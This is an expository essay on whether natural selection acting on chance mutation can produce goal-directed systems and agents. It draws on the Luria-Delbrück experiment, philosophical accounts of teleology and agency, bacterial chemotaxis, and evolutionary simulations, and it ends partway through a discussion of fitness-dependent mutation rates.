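# Evolution as a Source of Agency: Can Goal-Directed Systems Arise from Chance Variation?

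## What do "chance variation", "goal" and "agency" mean?

In water with more sugar at one end, swimming cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* tend to end up near the sugar. Each cell compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, and turns less often while it is rising. A bacterium has no brain and no representation of where the sugar is, but biologists still say that it swims in order to reach food. They also hold that its swimming machinery evolved by natural selection, an unplanned process acting on variation that arises without regard to what bacteria need. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a process can produce things with goals, and whether those things are agents, meaning roughly that they act towards ends of their own.

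Whether the bacterium is pursuing a goal depends on what counts as having one. On one view, it is enough that the cell reaches the sugar from many starting points and recovers when a current pushes it off course. On a second, the goal must already exist inside the cell as a stored instruction or a representation. On a third, reaching the sugar must matter to the cell, so that missing it is a failure by the cell's own standard and not just an observer's. On a fourth, the cell must descend from ancestors that survived because they did the same thing. All four views have defenders, and much of the dispute about evolution and agency is over which to accept.

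### Natural selection and what "chance" means

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that offspring resemble their parents in the respects in which the parents differ, and that some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. Suppose 1% of the cells in a culture carry a variant that gives them 5% more descendants per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and the carriers go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 190 generations (two and a half days, for a bacterium that divides every 19 minutes). The variant spreads because it has already helped the cells that carry it leave more descendants, and nothing in the calculation depends on the future.

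The three conditions leave open where the differences come from. Calling variation "chance" means only that a mutation's usefulness has no influence on whether it occurs. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, define random mutation in this way, as mutation that happens through chemical mechanisms that its functional consequences do not directly influence. Chance mutations still have causes, since copying errors in DNA result from ordinary chemistry. They are also not all equally likely, because some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. Similarly, a loaded die may land on six more often than on other numbers, but a player's bet on six does not make that result any more likely.

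### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy broth clears as the cells die, and hours or days later often turns cloudy again with cells that the virus cannot harm. Many bacteriologists of the early twentieth century, including Félix d'Herelle, thought that the virus itself induced this resistance. Others, including Macfarlane Burnet, thought that a few cells had mutated beforehand and that the virus had merely killed the rest. Testing single cells cannot settle the question, because the only way to find out whether a cell is resistant is to expose it to the virus, and the offspring of a survivor are resistant on either view.

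Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, got around the problem by comparing many separate cultures. They started each culture from a few hundred cells at most, so that it was very unlikely to contain a resistant cell at first, and let it grow to a hundred million or more. Then they spread the bacteria on plates already covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew.

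If the virus induces resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving contact with it. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. In this distribution the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, so different cultures should give similar counts.

If cells mutate before the test, the number of resistant cells should vary wildly between cultures. When time is measured so that the population grows as e^t, a mutation that happened a time τ before the test has left a clone of e^τ resistant cells. Early mutations are rarer because there were fewer cells to mutate, and their number falls off as e^(−τ). These two effects cancel in the mean, so every generation contributes equally. If each cell has a chance *a* of mutating per unit of time and the culture ends with N cells,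 the mean number of resistant cells is aNt. The variance depends on the square of clone size, so the contribution of each period grows as e^(2τ) × e^(−τ) = e^τ. The rare early mutations therefore dominate, and the variance is aN(e^t − 1). A limited set of cultures will usually not include the very earliest mutations, so Luria and Delbrück also calculated a smaller "likely" variance, which is still far above the mean. They compared this to a slot machine, where most short runs of play return less than the player put in and occasionally somebody hits the jackpot.

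The proportion of resistant cells varied from day to day, which looked like a fault in the work until the two researchers realised that the mutation hypothesis required large fluctuations. To rule out sloppy plating, they took ten samples from a single culture. These gave a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, as sampling error alone would produce. Twenty separate cultures gave a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven had no resistant colonies, one had 64 and one had 107. In a larger run, 29 of 87 cultures had none, and from that fraction they calculated a rate of about three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions.

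Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved that resistance arose by prior mutation only "in our case", and left open whether this was the general rule. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, point out that the original paper compared two pure hypotheses and never tested a mixture. They simulated 30 million cultures for each combination of mutation rates and compared the models by a Bayesian method that penalises extra parameters. Pure induction failed. Pure prior mutation and a mixture of both did about equally well, though neither closely fitted one of the two main data sets. Failing to exclude a mixture is not evidence that some resistance was induced, but it does mean that the 1943 data cannot support the universal claim that textbooks sometimes base on them.

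Luria and Delbrück were also somewhat lucky in their choice of strain. About half of bacteria have a CRISPR-Cas system, which stores a fragment of an attacking virus's DNA in the cell's own genome, where the cell's descendants inherit it. This heritable variation is fairly directly related to need. Luria and Delbrück's strain had no working CRISPR-Cas system, and Greenspan and Kukan think the results would otherwise have been less clear. For ordinary mutation, the finding has held up in other settings. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports the same wide fluctuation for gene duplications in another bacterium, where a rival theory was that the stress of starvation caused them. Chance variation is best taken as a well-supported account of most mutation, with known exceptions.

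### Goals without a planner

A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves. Biologists grew wary of such explanations because they seemed to require either a planner or a future event that causes an earlier one. For a while, some would say that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution unnecessary, and in 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for systems directed towards an end, so that biologists could describe the directedness without implying a planner or backward causation. Most biologists came to use "teleonomy" to mean the goal-directedness that natural selection produces in organisms.

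Ernst Mayr, who helped develop modern evolutionary theory, gave the word a narrower meaning. On Mayr's view, as the philosopher Samir Okasha describes it in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where the process stops. A salmon's journey, for example, ends at the stream where it hatched, and a bacterium's movement ends in water with more oxygen. Because the program exists before the process starts, the behaviour can be explained by an ordinary earlier cause rather than by a future event.

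Evolution, on this view, has no such program and no endpoint. Jacques Monod, the molecular biologist who wrote *Chance and Necessity* (1970), saw a tension here, because scientists assume that nature has no purposes, yet every organism seems to have a project. He resolved it by arguing that, of life's two basic properties, accurate copying came before purposeful structure. Once something copies itself faithfully, it also copies its accidents, and the accidents that help it copy itself become more common. Among swimming cells, a variant that happens to turn less often when sugar is rising leaves more descendants than one that turns at random, and those descendants inherit the tendency. After many such rounds there are cells that steer, though nothing aimed at producing them. This is not a contradiction, because a process need not share the properties of what it produces.

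"Goal-directed" may not pick out one kind of thing. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to define it by behaviour alone. On his account, a goal-directed system can reach its endpoint by different routes (plasticity) and adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it (persistence), as the human body does when it holds the water content of the blood near 90%. A marble in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point, so Nagel added a condition to exclude it. Okasha judges that no version of this approach both excludes the marble and identifies a single goal for each process. Feedback also fails to explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. Okasha finds similar problems with Mayr's appeal to programs, because the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings and the genome is not much like a list of instructions.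 One idea that might survive is that a goal-directed system has some inner state that represents the endpoint. If that fails too, Okasha thinks, goal-directed systems may have nothing in common except that they all remind people of a person trying to do something.

A goal also differs from a function. Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the day to keep their light level constant. If an experimenter moves the lamp, they follow it. But constant light is probably not what made this habit beneficial. Wright thought the benefit was oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton avoid predators. The state a system steers by can therefore differ from the benefit that explains why it steers, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

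### Four concepts of an agent

Agency requires more than goal-directedness, though writers differ on how much more. Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency and thinks that describing organisms as agents is often just a useful "as if" description.

A *minimal* agent does something, rather than having something happen to it. A rat acts when it moves its own paw to a lever, because the immediate cause is inside the rat, but not when an experimenter lifts the paw. Hearts and dividing cells are also minimal agents. A species is not one when it goes extinct, because extinction happens to it. An *intelligent* agent, as artificial intelligence textbooks use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A *rational* agent, in the economist's sense, makes choices consistent enough to be described as maximising some quantity. For example, if it picks A over B and B over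 C, it also picks A over C. Describing it this way implies nothing about its psychology. An *intentional* agent acts because of what it believes, wants and intends.

A thermostat is both a minimal agent and an intelligent one, since it registers the temperature and switches the heating. So is the bacterium. Neither has beliefs or desires, and the economist's concept is hard to apply to them because it is unclear what would count as a choice for either. A person walking to the kitchen for a sandwich is an agent in all four senses, though only approximately in the economist's, because real people's choices are not perfectly consistent.

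It is odd, though, to put the bacterium and the thermostat in the same category. Okasha argues that they end up together because none of the four concepts captures autonomy. An immune system also senses and responds, but few people would call it an agent in its own right.

### A definition from self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, try to supply what is missing. They set three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

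*Individuality* means that the system itself determines what belongs to it. A cell does this through a network of processes, including those that build its membrane, in which each process would run down without others. A desk, lamp and papers, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. This proved awkward to define. Supplying the energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still acting. Statistical influence will not do either, since a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E that of its environment, with each affecting the other under a set of conditions Q:

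dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The third equation, unlike the first two, is asymmetrical because, for some interval T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. A diver's leg muscles, for example, move the diver from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The paper concedes that the choice of what to treat as a condition and what as a variable is often up to the modeller, so this part of the definition remains unfinished.

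*Normativity* means that the system regulates the exchange by a standard of its own, one that it can fail to meet. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body, but they are not actions because the person does not regulate them by such a standard. A cell's standard comes from its precarious state, since it has to keep doing certain things or it will fall apart. The conditions have to hold together. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother is the one acting.

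| | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming to sugar | Person fetching a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No: people decide what counts as part of it | Yes: it builds and repairs itself | Yes |
| Asymmetry | Arguably: it switches the heating | Yes: it drives and redirects its swimming | Yes |
| Own norms | No: someone else sets the dial | Yes: without food it breaks down | Yes |

The thermostat does not qualify because, according to Barandiaran and colleagues, an artefact's identity depends on the people who use it, and meeting a standard imposed from outside is not agency. A thermostat is not harmed if it lets the house freeze. The bacterium meets all three conditions. The person does too, but only in the case of the sandwich, since the definition applies to one interaction at a time and the same person's tremor would not qualify. On this account, life is sufficient for agency but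 not necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in a comparable way. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still builds on self-maintaining organisation, and describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

### Causing agents and grounding agency

That definition does not require ancestors. A cell that a chemist had assembled molecule by molecule would satisfy it as long as the cell kept itself going and steered accordingly. Mayr's account requires an evolved program, so on a strict reading the new cell's swimming would not be goal-directed, even if it swam exactly like an evolved cell.

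People often confuse two questions about selection and agency. The causal question is whether natural selection, working on chance variation, can produce agents where there were none. The grounding question is whether having come about by selection is part of what makes something an agent, or part of what gives it the goals it has. Selection might simply be a cause of agency, as lightning is a cause of forest fires, since a fire started by a dropped match is still a fire. Or an origin in selection might be part of what makes something an agent or gives it its goals, just as a banknote must come from the central bank to be genuine, and even a perfect copy from a private press is a forgery.

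Someone can accept that selection produced every agent on Earth but deny that this history has anything to do with why they are agents. Someone else can hold that the history is necessary but not sufficient, since hearts also have a history of selection and are not agents. A third person can grant every fact about mutation and survival but doubt the causal claim, because selection could not begin until something agent-like was already there to reproduce. Experiments and models bear directly on the causal question. They help much less with the grounding question, because two people can agree about every step by which the bacterium came to swim towards sugar and still disagree about whether the sugar is its goal.

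## How can blind selection build a system that steers?

To steer towards sugar, a bacterium needs a part that registers the sugar, a part that changes how it swims, and a link between the two. Chance variation will almost never produce all of these at once. But if one useful change appears and spreads, the next can happen in a cell that already has the first, and so on. Biologists call this cumulative selection.

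A rough calculation shows how much time selection saves when each mutation is useful as it arises. Suppose that a piece of machinery requires four particular mutations, each of which happens once in a billion cell divisions, and that a culture holds a billion cells dividing every 20 minutes. All four would happen together once in 10^36 divisions, which would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe. Now suppose that each mutation, added to the ones before it, gives a cell 5% more descendants per generation. Each mutation occurs about once a generation somewhere in the culture. Most new mutants die out by chance, but the descendants of one that gets established grow from a single cell to 99% of the culture in about 520 generations. Four such rounds take about a month.

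The estimate of a month assumes that every stage is an improvement. Selection would not favour the first three mutations if they did nothing until the fourth arrived, and a sensor with nothing attached to it seems useless in the same way. So whether selection can build steering depends largely on whether a very crude version would be useful and could be made from few parts, or from parts that already had another function.

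### Feedback and biased wandering

The simplest form of steering is negative feedback, in which a departure from some state sets off a change that reduces the departure. If x is the current state and x* the state to which the system returns, then

dx/dt = −k(x − x*), with k greater than zero

A heating system that halves its temperature error every ten minutes will reduce an error of 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1. A marble in a bowl follows a similar equation. But a control system has separate parts for measuring the error and correcting it, so a mutation can change the target or the strength of the correction without changing the rest.

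A bacterium cannot easily set its heading this way. Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a moving cell always absorbs slightly more molecules at its front than at its back, so comparing its two ends would make every direction look good. Collisions with water molecules also turn the cell by as much as 90° within ten seconds. The cell can, however, change how often it makes a random move.

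A case with only two places shows why this is enough. Suppose that an object leaves place A with probability 0.1 per step and place B with probability 0.4. Let p be its long-run share of time in A. Over a long period, departures from A must balance departures from B:

0.1p = 0.4(1 − p), so p = 0.8

The object spends 80% of its time in A and 20% in B, because an average stay lasts 10 steps in A and only 2.5 in B. If a thousand such objects start out evenly split, 650 are in A after one step, 725 after two and about 762 after three, and the gap to the final 800 halves with each step. The objects collect in A without any information about where it is. They still collect in the places they seldom leave when there are many places and each next place is chosen at random.

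An object is a self-biasing system if its leaving probabilities depend on an internal state that changes with what the object encounters. The random move does not have to be through space; it could be a mutation, if a cell's condition altered its mutation rate.

### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims with about six helical filaments, each turned by its own motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell "tumbles" roughly in place. In unchanging surroundings, runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 second. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports an average change of direction of 68° in a thin liquid, compared with 90° if the new direction were completely random. The chance of a tumble at any moment hardly depends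 on the time since the last one.

A short chain of proteins controls the tumbling. Receptors in the cell membrane bind attractant outside the cell and hold an enzyme called CheA on the inside. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, CheY with phosphate is the tumble signal, because it binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal fades quickly when CheA slows down. Attractant on the receptors slows CheA, so the cell tumbles less.

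With only these parts, the cell would make long runs wherever there was a lot of sugar, in whichever direction it happened to be going. To respond to an increase, it needs some trace of how much sugar there was a moment ago. The receptors carry that trace in the form of methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds them and another, CheB, removes them. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* models this as negative integral feedback, in which the correction builds up for as long as an error lasts. In its simplest form, with *a* for receptor activity, *a*₀ for its resting level, *m* for the amount of methylation and τ for the time the adjustment takes,

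dm/dt = (a₀ − a)/τ

When sugar rises, *a* drops at once and the run gets longer. Because *a* is below *a*₀, methylation increases and pushes *a* back up over a few seconds. Methylation stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀, so the cell returns to ordinary tumbling at any steady sugar level. If the sugar keeps rising, methylation lags behind and the runs stay long. The feedback loop therefore holds receptor activity steady, and the cell climbs towards sugar because the loop acts slowly.

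Berg describes how experimenters measured this memory. They stuck a cell to glass by one filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave it very short pulses of attractant. For about a second after a pulse, the motor spent more time than usual turning in the running direction. For the next three seconds it spent less, and the two effects were equal in size. The cell therefore compares the last second with the three seconds before it. Mutants without CheR and CheB lacked the three-second decrease. The response is also very sensitive. If attractant occupies one more receptor out of roughly 600, the share of time that the motor turns in the running direction briefly rises by about 0.1.

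Berg reports another experiment, from 1974, in which an enzyme produced attractant evenly throughout the liquid. No direction was better than any other, but all the runs got longer, as expected if the cells were responding to change over time and had no information about direction. The cells also don't respond to the food value of what they sense. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reprints 1969 experiments by Julius Adler in which mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam strongly towards it. Glycerol, on which *E. coli* grows well, did not attract the bacteria.

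### How fast is the drift?

Suppose first that a cell can swim only straight up or straight down a gradient, at 20 µm per second. Let runs up last 1.5 seconds and runs down 1 second, about the ratio that *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* cites from earlier measurements on many cells. One run each way takes the cell 30 µm up and 20 µm down, a net gain of 10 µm. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so the cell drifts upwards at about 3.7 µm per second.

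Real cells swim in three dimensions, and most of their runs go partly sideways. Let θ be the angle between a run and the gradient, and c = cos θ, so that c is 1 for a run straight up, 0 for a sideways run and −1 for a run straight down. Berg reports that runs up the gradient get longer and runs down it do not get shorter, so let a run last 1 + 0.5c seconds when it heads upwards and 1 second otherwise. If tumbles pick directions at random, all values of c are equally likely. The basic 1-second part of the runs then cancels out between up and down, and only the extra time counts:

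average gain per run = 20 × ½ ∫₀¹ 0.5c² dc ≈ 1.67 µm  
average time per run and tumble = 1 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 1.225 s  
drift ≈ 1.4 µm per second

That is about 7% of the swimming speed, or 80 µm a minute. Berg's computer simulation, which included the four-second memory and the jostling by water molecules, gave 1.7 µm per second, or 8%. In the one track that Berg shows, most of the progress came from two of the 35 runs. In *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, Grognot and Taute (2021) tracked thousands of real cells in three dimensions. The cells swam at about 30 µm per second and drifted at 2.7 µm per second, or 9% of their speed, toward an attractant that they cannot digest.

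Steering of this kind wastes most of the cell's swimming, but it works even with poor information. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) adds random error to the cell's estimate of whether things are improving, and concludes that run-and-tumble steering can be remarkably robust in shallow gradients. Errors that lengthen some runs and shorten others, regardless of direction, average out over many runs, while the small effect of the gradient adds up. This matters for evolution because the first version of the machinery was presumably noisy.

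### Could a cruder version have come first?

Goldstein and Soyer (2008), in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, simulated 1,000 bacteria whose proteins did not affect one another at first. Each bacterium had two to five proteins, including a receptor that responded to a signal in the surroundings and one that could trigger tumbling. The bacteria moved for 5,000 steps on a 100 × 100 square whose opposite edges were joined. The signal peaked in the middle, and all the bacteria started where it was about a three-thousandth of its peak.

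The program filled each place in the next generation by drawing five bacteria at random and copying the one that had met the most signal. One copy in ten had a mutation, which added a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, to the strength of one connection. The programmers supplied the receptor, the motor and the standard of success, but left the wiring to mutation and selection.

Steering evolved in every run and improved rapidly over the early generations, but the evolved rule was the opposite of *E. coli*'s. With no memory, the virtual bacteria swam nearly straight where the signal was weak and tumbled a lot where it was strong. They gathered around the signal for the same reason that the objects in the two-state example gather in A. If cells tumble on 60% of steps in one place and 20% in another, they swim away on 40% of steps in the first and 80% in the second, so about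 twice as many end up where they tumble more.

Two proteins were enough for this, and Goldstein and Soyer suggest that even they may be unnecessary. Some *E. coli* mutants that lack most of the chemotaxis proteins still collect near attractants, possibly because digesting the attractant raises the level of fumarate, a by-product that binds to the motor and makes the cell tumble. If so, crude steering needs no dedicated sensor, because ordinary digestion already makes tumbling depend on the attractant level. This is a plausible solution to the problem of the useless intermediate, but it is still a hypothesis.

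The simulations never produced the full *E. coli* system. Five runs that began with an *E. coli*-like pathway all lost it. When the programmers made the signal scarce or variable, some of the evolved pathways showed partial memory. One returned completely to its resting state, but only within a narrow range of background levels.

Soyer and Goldstein (2011), in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, looked for a route from one system to the other. Tumbling where the signal is strong works only if tumbles take time, since an instant tumble doesn't keep the cell there any longer. They modelled cells that swim left, swim right or tumble, and varied how long tumbles last and how sensitive the cells are. The memoryless rule did best with low sensitivity and long tumbles, while the memory-based rule did best with high sensitivity. A cell in between could use both rules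 by adding the outputs of two pathways. The best mixture was 76% memoryless and 24% memory-based at a total sensitivity of 1 (in the model's units), and about 20% and 80% at 100. The best mixture shifts gradually as sensitivity increases, and performance never has to fall. Another possible route, adding memory to the "tumble where it is good" rule and then reversing the rule, looked worse because the halfway stage performed poorly.

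The two rules also differ in how they get cells to the food. Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011), in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, distinguish drifting towards good regions from accumulating in them, and find that without adaptation chemotaxis depends mostly on diffusion. Cells without adaptation wander until they happen to reach a good region, and then tend to stay there.

All of this is modelling, and a smooth path in a model is not evidence that any lineage took it. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) experimented on living cells in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*. They deleted single chemotaxis genes from *E. coli* and let the bacteria evolve for 30 rounds on soft agar, a jelly in which cells spread by following the food gradients they create as they eat. The researchers selected for spreading and relied on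 natural mutations.

Strains without CheR, the enzyme that adds methyl groups, hardly spread at first, but after the 30 rounds they spread about half as far as normal bacteria. In the line that Kargeti and colleagues analyzed, the mutations appeared in the order that gave the largest gain at each step. A change to a receptor came first, followed by changes to CheZ, to a part of the motor's export machinery, and to CheB. When the researchers put the mutations into the original strain, singly and in combination, it spread better as they combined more of them. Most of the mutations did little or nothing for normal bacteria. Their value depended on what was already broken, so a mutation that is useful at one stage of a lineage may be useless at another.

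The evolved cells steered without having recovered their memory. In a gradient, their runs got longer in both directions, but more so on the way up, enough to produce a drift comparable to that of the strain the experiment started with. Chance mutations and selection had produced a different way of steering within several hundred generations, but in a cell that still had nearly all the machinery. Strains without CheA, CheY, CheW (which helps hold the complex together) or the receptors did not recover at all, and neither did a strain that lacked both CheR and CheB. The experiment is good evidence for cumulative repair, but only indirect evidence about how the core of the system first arose.

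### Programs that follow a path

Simulations can start with much less. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for space. The researchers ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs. The ancestor was 100 instructions long and could only copy itself. The researchers had added instructions to Avida for moving, turning, sensing the current square and comparing numbers, which mutations could insert into the programs. Each program lived on its own grid with a winding path of food. Each new square of path doubled a bonus that made the program run faster and so copy itself sooner, while each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

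A program cannot detect the end of a path without stepping over it, so the researchers thought one wasted step was the best possible result. But in one population they found a program that avoided the wasted step on paths with right turns by counting its steps and turning back before the end. They had not rewarded counting and were surprised to find it.

Avida keeps every ancestor, so the researchers could trace the counter's evolution over about 11,200 generations. The ability to move appeared within the first seven generations and nearly doubled fitness. One piece of the future counter was complete by about generation 360 but gave no immediate advantage. Around generation 1,575, three simultaneous mutations produced most of another piece and lowered fitness to about 97% of the parent's. A later mutation completed that piece and nearly quadrupled the speed at which the program ran. Two loops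 merged around generation 3,300, with no effect on fitness at first. Around generation 9,625, an instruction inserted ahead of the counter pushed another instruction to position 128 in the program. The counter used that position as its stopping number, so it now stopped after 127 steps, which happened to suit the right-turn paths.

Useless steps and even slightly harmful ones can persist, as they did here, long enough to become part of something useful, so the calculation at the start was too strict in assuming that every step must help. In earlier Avida work that Grabowski and colleagues describe, complex logical functions also evolved by building on simpler ones. Such sequences may be rare, though, and the counter evolved in only one of the 50 populations. The counter was also brittle. When the researchers lengthened a familiar right-turn path, the program turned back too early. On an unfamiliar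 left-turn path, it took the first turn the wrong way and never copied itself. Selection had tuned it to regularities in four particular paths, and it had no general ability to follow paths.

The programmers of both these models chose a task and rewarded success at it, but Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev set no task in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*. Their 200 simulated creatures lived in a row of 900 cells where grass grew at random. Every action used energy, a creature with no energy died, and two neighbours that tried to mate at the same moment had a child. A network with nine inputs and seven possible actions controlled each creature, and the strengths of the 63 connections between inputs and actions could mutate.

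Two of the inputs were "motivations", calculated from the creature's energy reserve R and the ideal reserve R₀. The motivation to eat was (R₀ − R)/R₀, or zero if R was above R₀. The motivation to mate was 2R/R₀, up to a maximum of 1. A creature with a tenth of the ideal reserve had a motivation to eat of 0.9 and a motivation to mate of 0.2. At four-fifths of the ideal reserve, the figures were 0.2 and 1. At the start, these inputs had no effect on behaviour. The programmers had built in reflexes that made the creatures eat any grass they saw, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away if they had neighbours on both sides.

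The creatures evolved to rest when nothing was in view, with or without the motivations. Where the motivation inputs worked, the creatures also evolved to use them as switches, so that hungry ones stopped trying to mate and well-fed ones mostly tried to mate. This affected survival. When grass appeared in a cell with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per step, every population died out. At 1 in 200, only the population with motivations survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, and the one with motivations grew larger.

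Burtsev and colleagues call this the emergence of purposeful behaviour, which overstates the result. The programmers supplied the hunger signal and decided how it would depend on energy. Only the connection between that signal and the choice among reflexes evolved. This is still an advance on the virtual bacteria, because creatures in the same surroundings now behaved differently depending on their own condition.

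### A search that looked ahead

All these models start with a body, but *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) starts without one. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule for changing state based on the states of their neighbours. The study used Lenia, a cellular automaton in which some rules and starting patterns produce a blob that holds together and glides across the grid. Most of these blobs are fragile, and the ones that people had found by hand often fell apart when they hit an obstacle.

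Hamon and colleagues wanted blobs that could survive collisions and keep moving. Their program chose a target position on the grid, ran the automaton, and measured how far the result was from a compact blob at the target. It then used gradient descent to calculate and make small changes to the rule and the starting pattern that would reduce that distance. The targets gradually moved further away and into areas with obstacles. Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 gave stable moving blobs, and 261 of those survived at least 95% of the obstacle tests. With the same amount of computing, random search tried 117,000 sets and found 20 that did as well. It could try more sets because the directed search used many simulations to refine each of its 1,600, but the directed search still found about 13 times as many that passed.

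The blobs have no sensors. An obstacle affects a blob only by deforming it, and the deformation spreads through the blob and can change its direction. Many blobs survived changes of scale and other disturbances that were not part of the search. This goes further than the evolutionary models in showing that something can hold itself together and find its way past obstacles without a central controller. But the blobs did not arise by natural selection. They did not compete to leave descendants, and the changes to the rules were not chance variation, because the program calculated in advance which changes would bring the result closer to the target. The 20 successes of random search show that blind variation can produce such patterns, but not that selection would build on them.

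| | Supplied by the programmers | Left to the search | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Soyer | Receptor, motor, proteins | Connections between proteins | Signal encountered |
| Grabowski and colleagues | Self-copying; available instructions for sensing and moving | Any program that used those instructions | Faster copying for staying on the path |
| Burtsev and colleagues | Body, senses, reflexes, motivation signals | Resting; any use of the motivations | Surviving and mating |
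| Hamon and colleagues | General form of the rule, obstacles, targets | Body and responses to obstacles | Closeness to a target |

### When does steering count as agency?

Selection acting on chance variation can produce steering, sometimes with only a few parts. Whether the result is an agent depends on the definition. The virtual bacteria are agents in the sense that artificial intelligence textbooks use, since they sense their surroundings and respond. But they fail the test that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, because the program maintains them whatever they do, and a bacterium that never finds the signal is unaffected until the program selects the next generation. Burtsev's creatures can starve, but only because a programmer wrote a rule that removes them when a number reaches zero.

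Hamon and colleagues count a pattern as a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, keeps itself intact and behaves effectively in its surroundings. Their blobs meet this standard even though natural selection did not produce them. The virtual bacteria evolved by natural selection but do not meet it.

The *E. coli* strain that lost CheR is a more telling case. Before the experiment, it already built and repaired itself and would have died without food, but its swimming did not depend on where the food was until it acquired a handful of mutations. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, this would be a change from merely moving to acting, and selection on chance variation brought it about. But the mutations could have this effect only because the cell already had to maintain itself to survive.

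## Can evolved systems bias their own future variation?

*E. coli* gathers near sugar by changing how often it turns, though the direction of each turn is random. Mutations also move a line of descent at random, from one heritable type to another. If cells mutated more when doing badly and less when doing well, their descendants should collect in the types that do well, much as swimming cells collect near sugar. Many bacteria do mutate more under stress. J. H. van Hateren of the University of Groningen argues that this small addition to natural selection gives organisms genuine goals, whereas ordinary selection produces only the appearance of them.

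### A mutation rate that depends on fitness

*Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) begins with an ordinary model of natural selection. A number h stands for an organism's heritable type, and E for the type that would suit the environment best. E changes unpredictably over time, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast. If n is the number of organisms of type h, then

τ dn/dt = Λ ∗ (f n) − n

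Here τ is a typical lifetime and f is fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring per lifetime. The term Λ ∗ stands for mutation, which spreads offspring over the neighbouring types in a bell curve with standard deviation λ. Van Hateren calls λ the mutation rate, although in the equation it is the typical size of a mutational step. Without mutation, the equation becomes τ dn/dt = (f − 1)n, so a type multiplies when f is above 1 and dwindles when f is below 1. Fitness depends on how well the type matches the environment and on how crowded the environment is:

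f = 3 × exp(−(h − E)²/50) × exp(−N/10,000)

N is the total number of organisms. Without crowding, a perfectly matched type has a fitness of 3, a type 5 units away has 1.8, and a type 10 units away has 0.4. A fixed λ of about 2 works best. If λ is very small, the population can't keep up when E moves quickly, and if it is very large, the offspring of well-matched organisms scatter into worse types.

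Van Hateren's extension lets λ vary. Each organism forms an internal estimate f̂ of its own fitness. A real bacterium might base such an estimate on a shortage of nutrients or the presence of a toxin. The estimate then sets λ:

λ = 2 × 1.8/(f̂ + 0.1)

If the estimates are accurate, a perfectly matched organism has a λ of about 1.2 and one that is 10 units off has a λ of about 7. About 22% of the second organism's offspring land within 5 units of the best type, compared with 0.6% if λ stayed at 2. But about 24% land at least 15 units away, which is worse than their parent. The estimate changes only the variance of the mutations. Their mean stays at zero because the organism cannot tell which direction would help.

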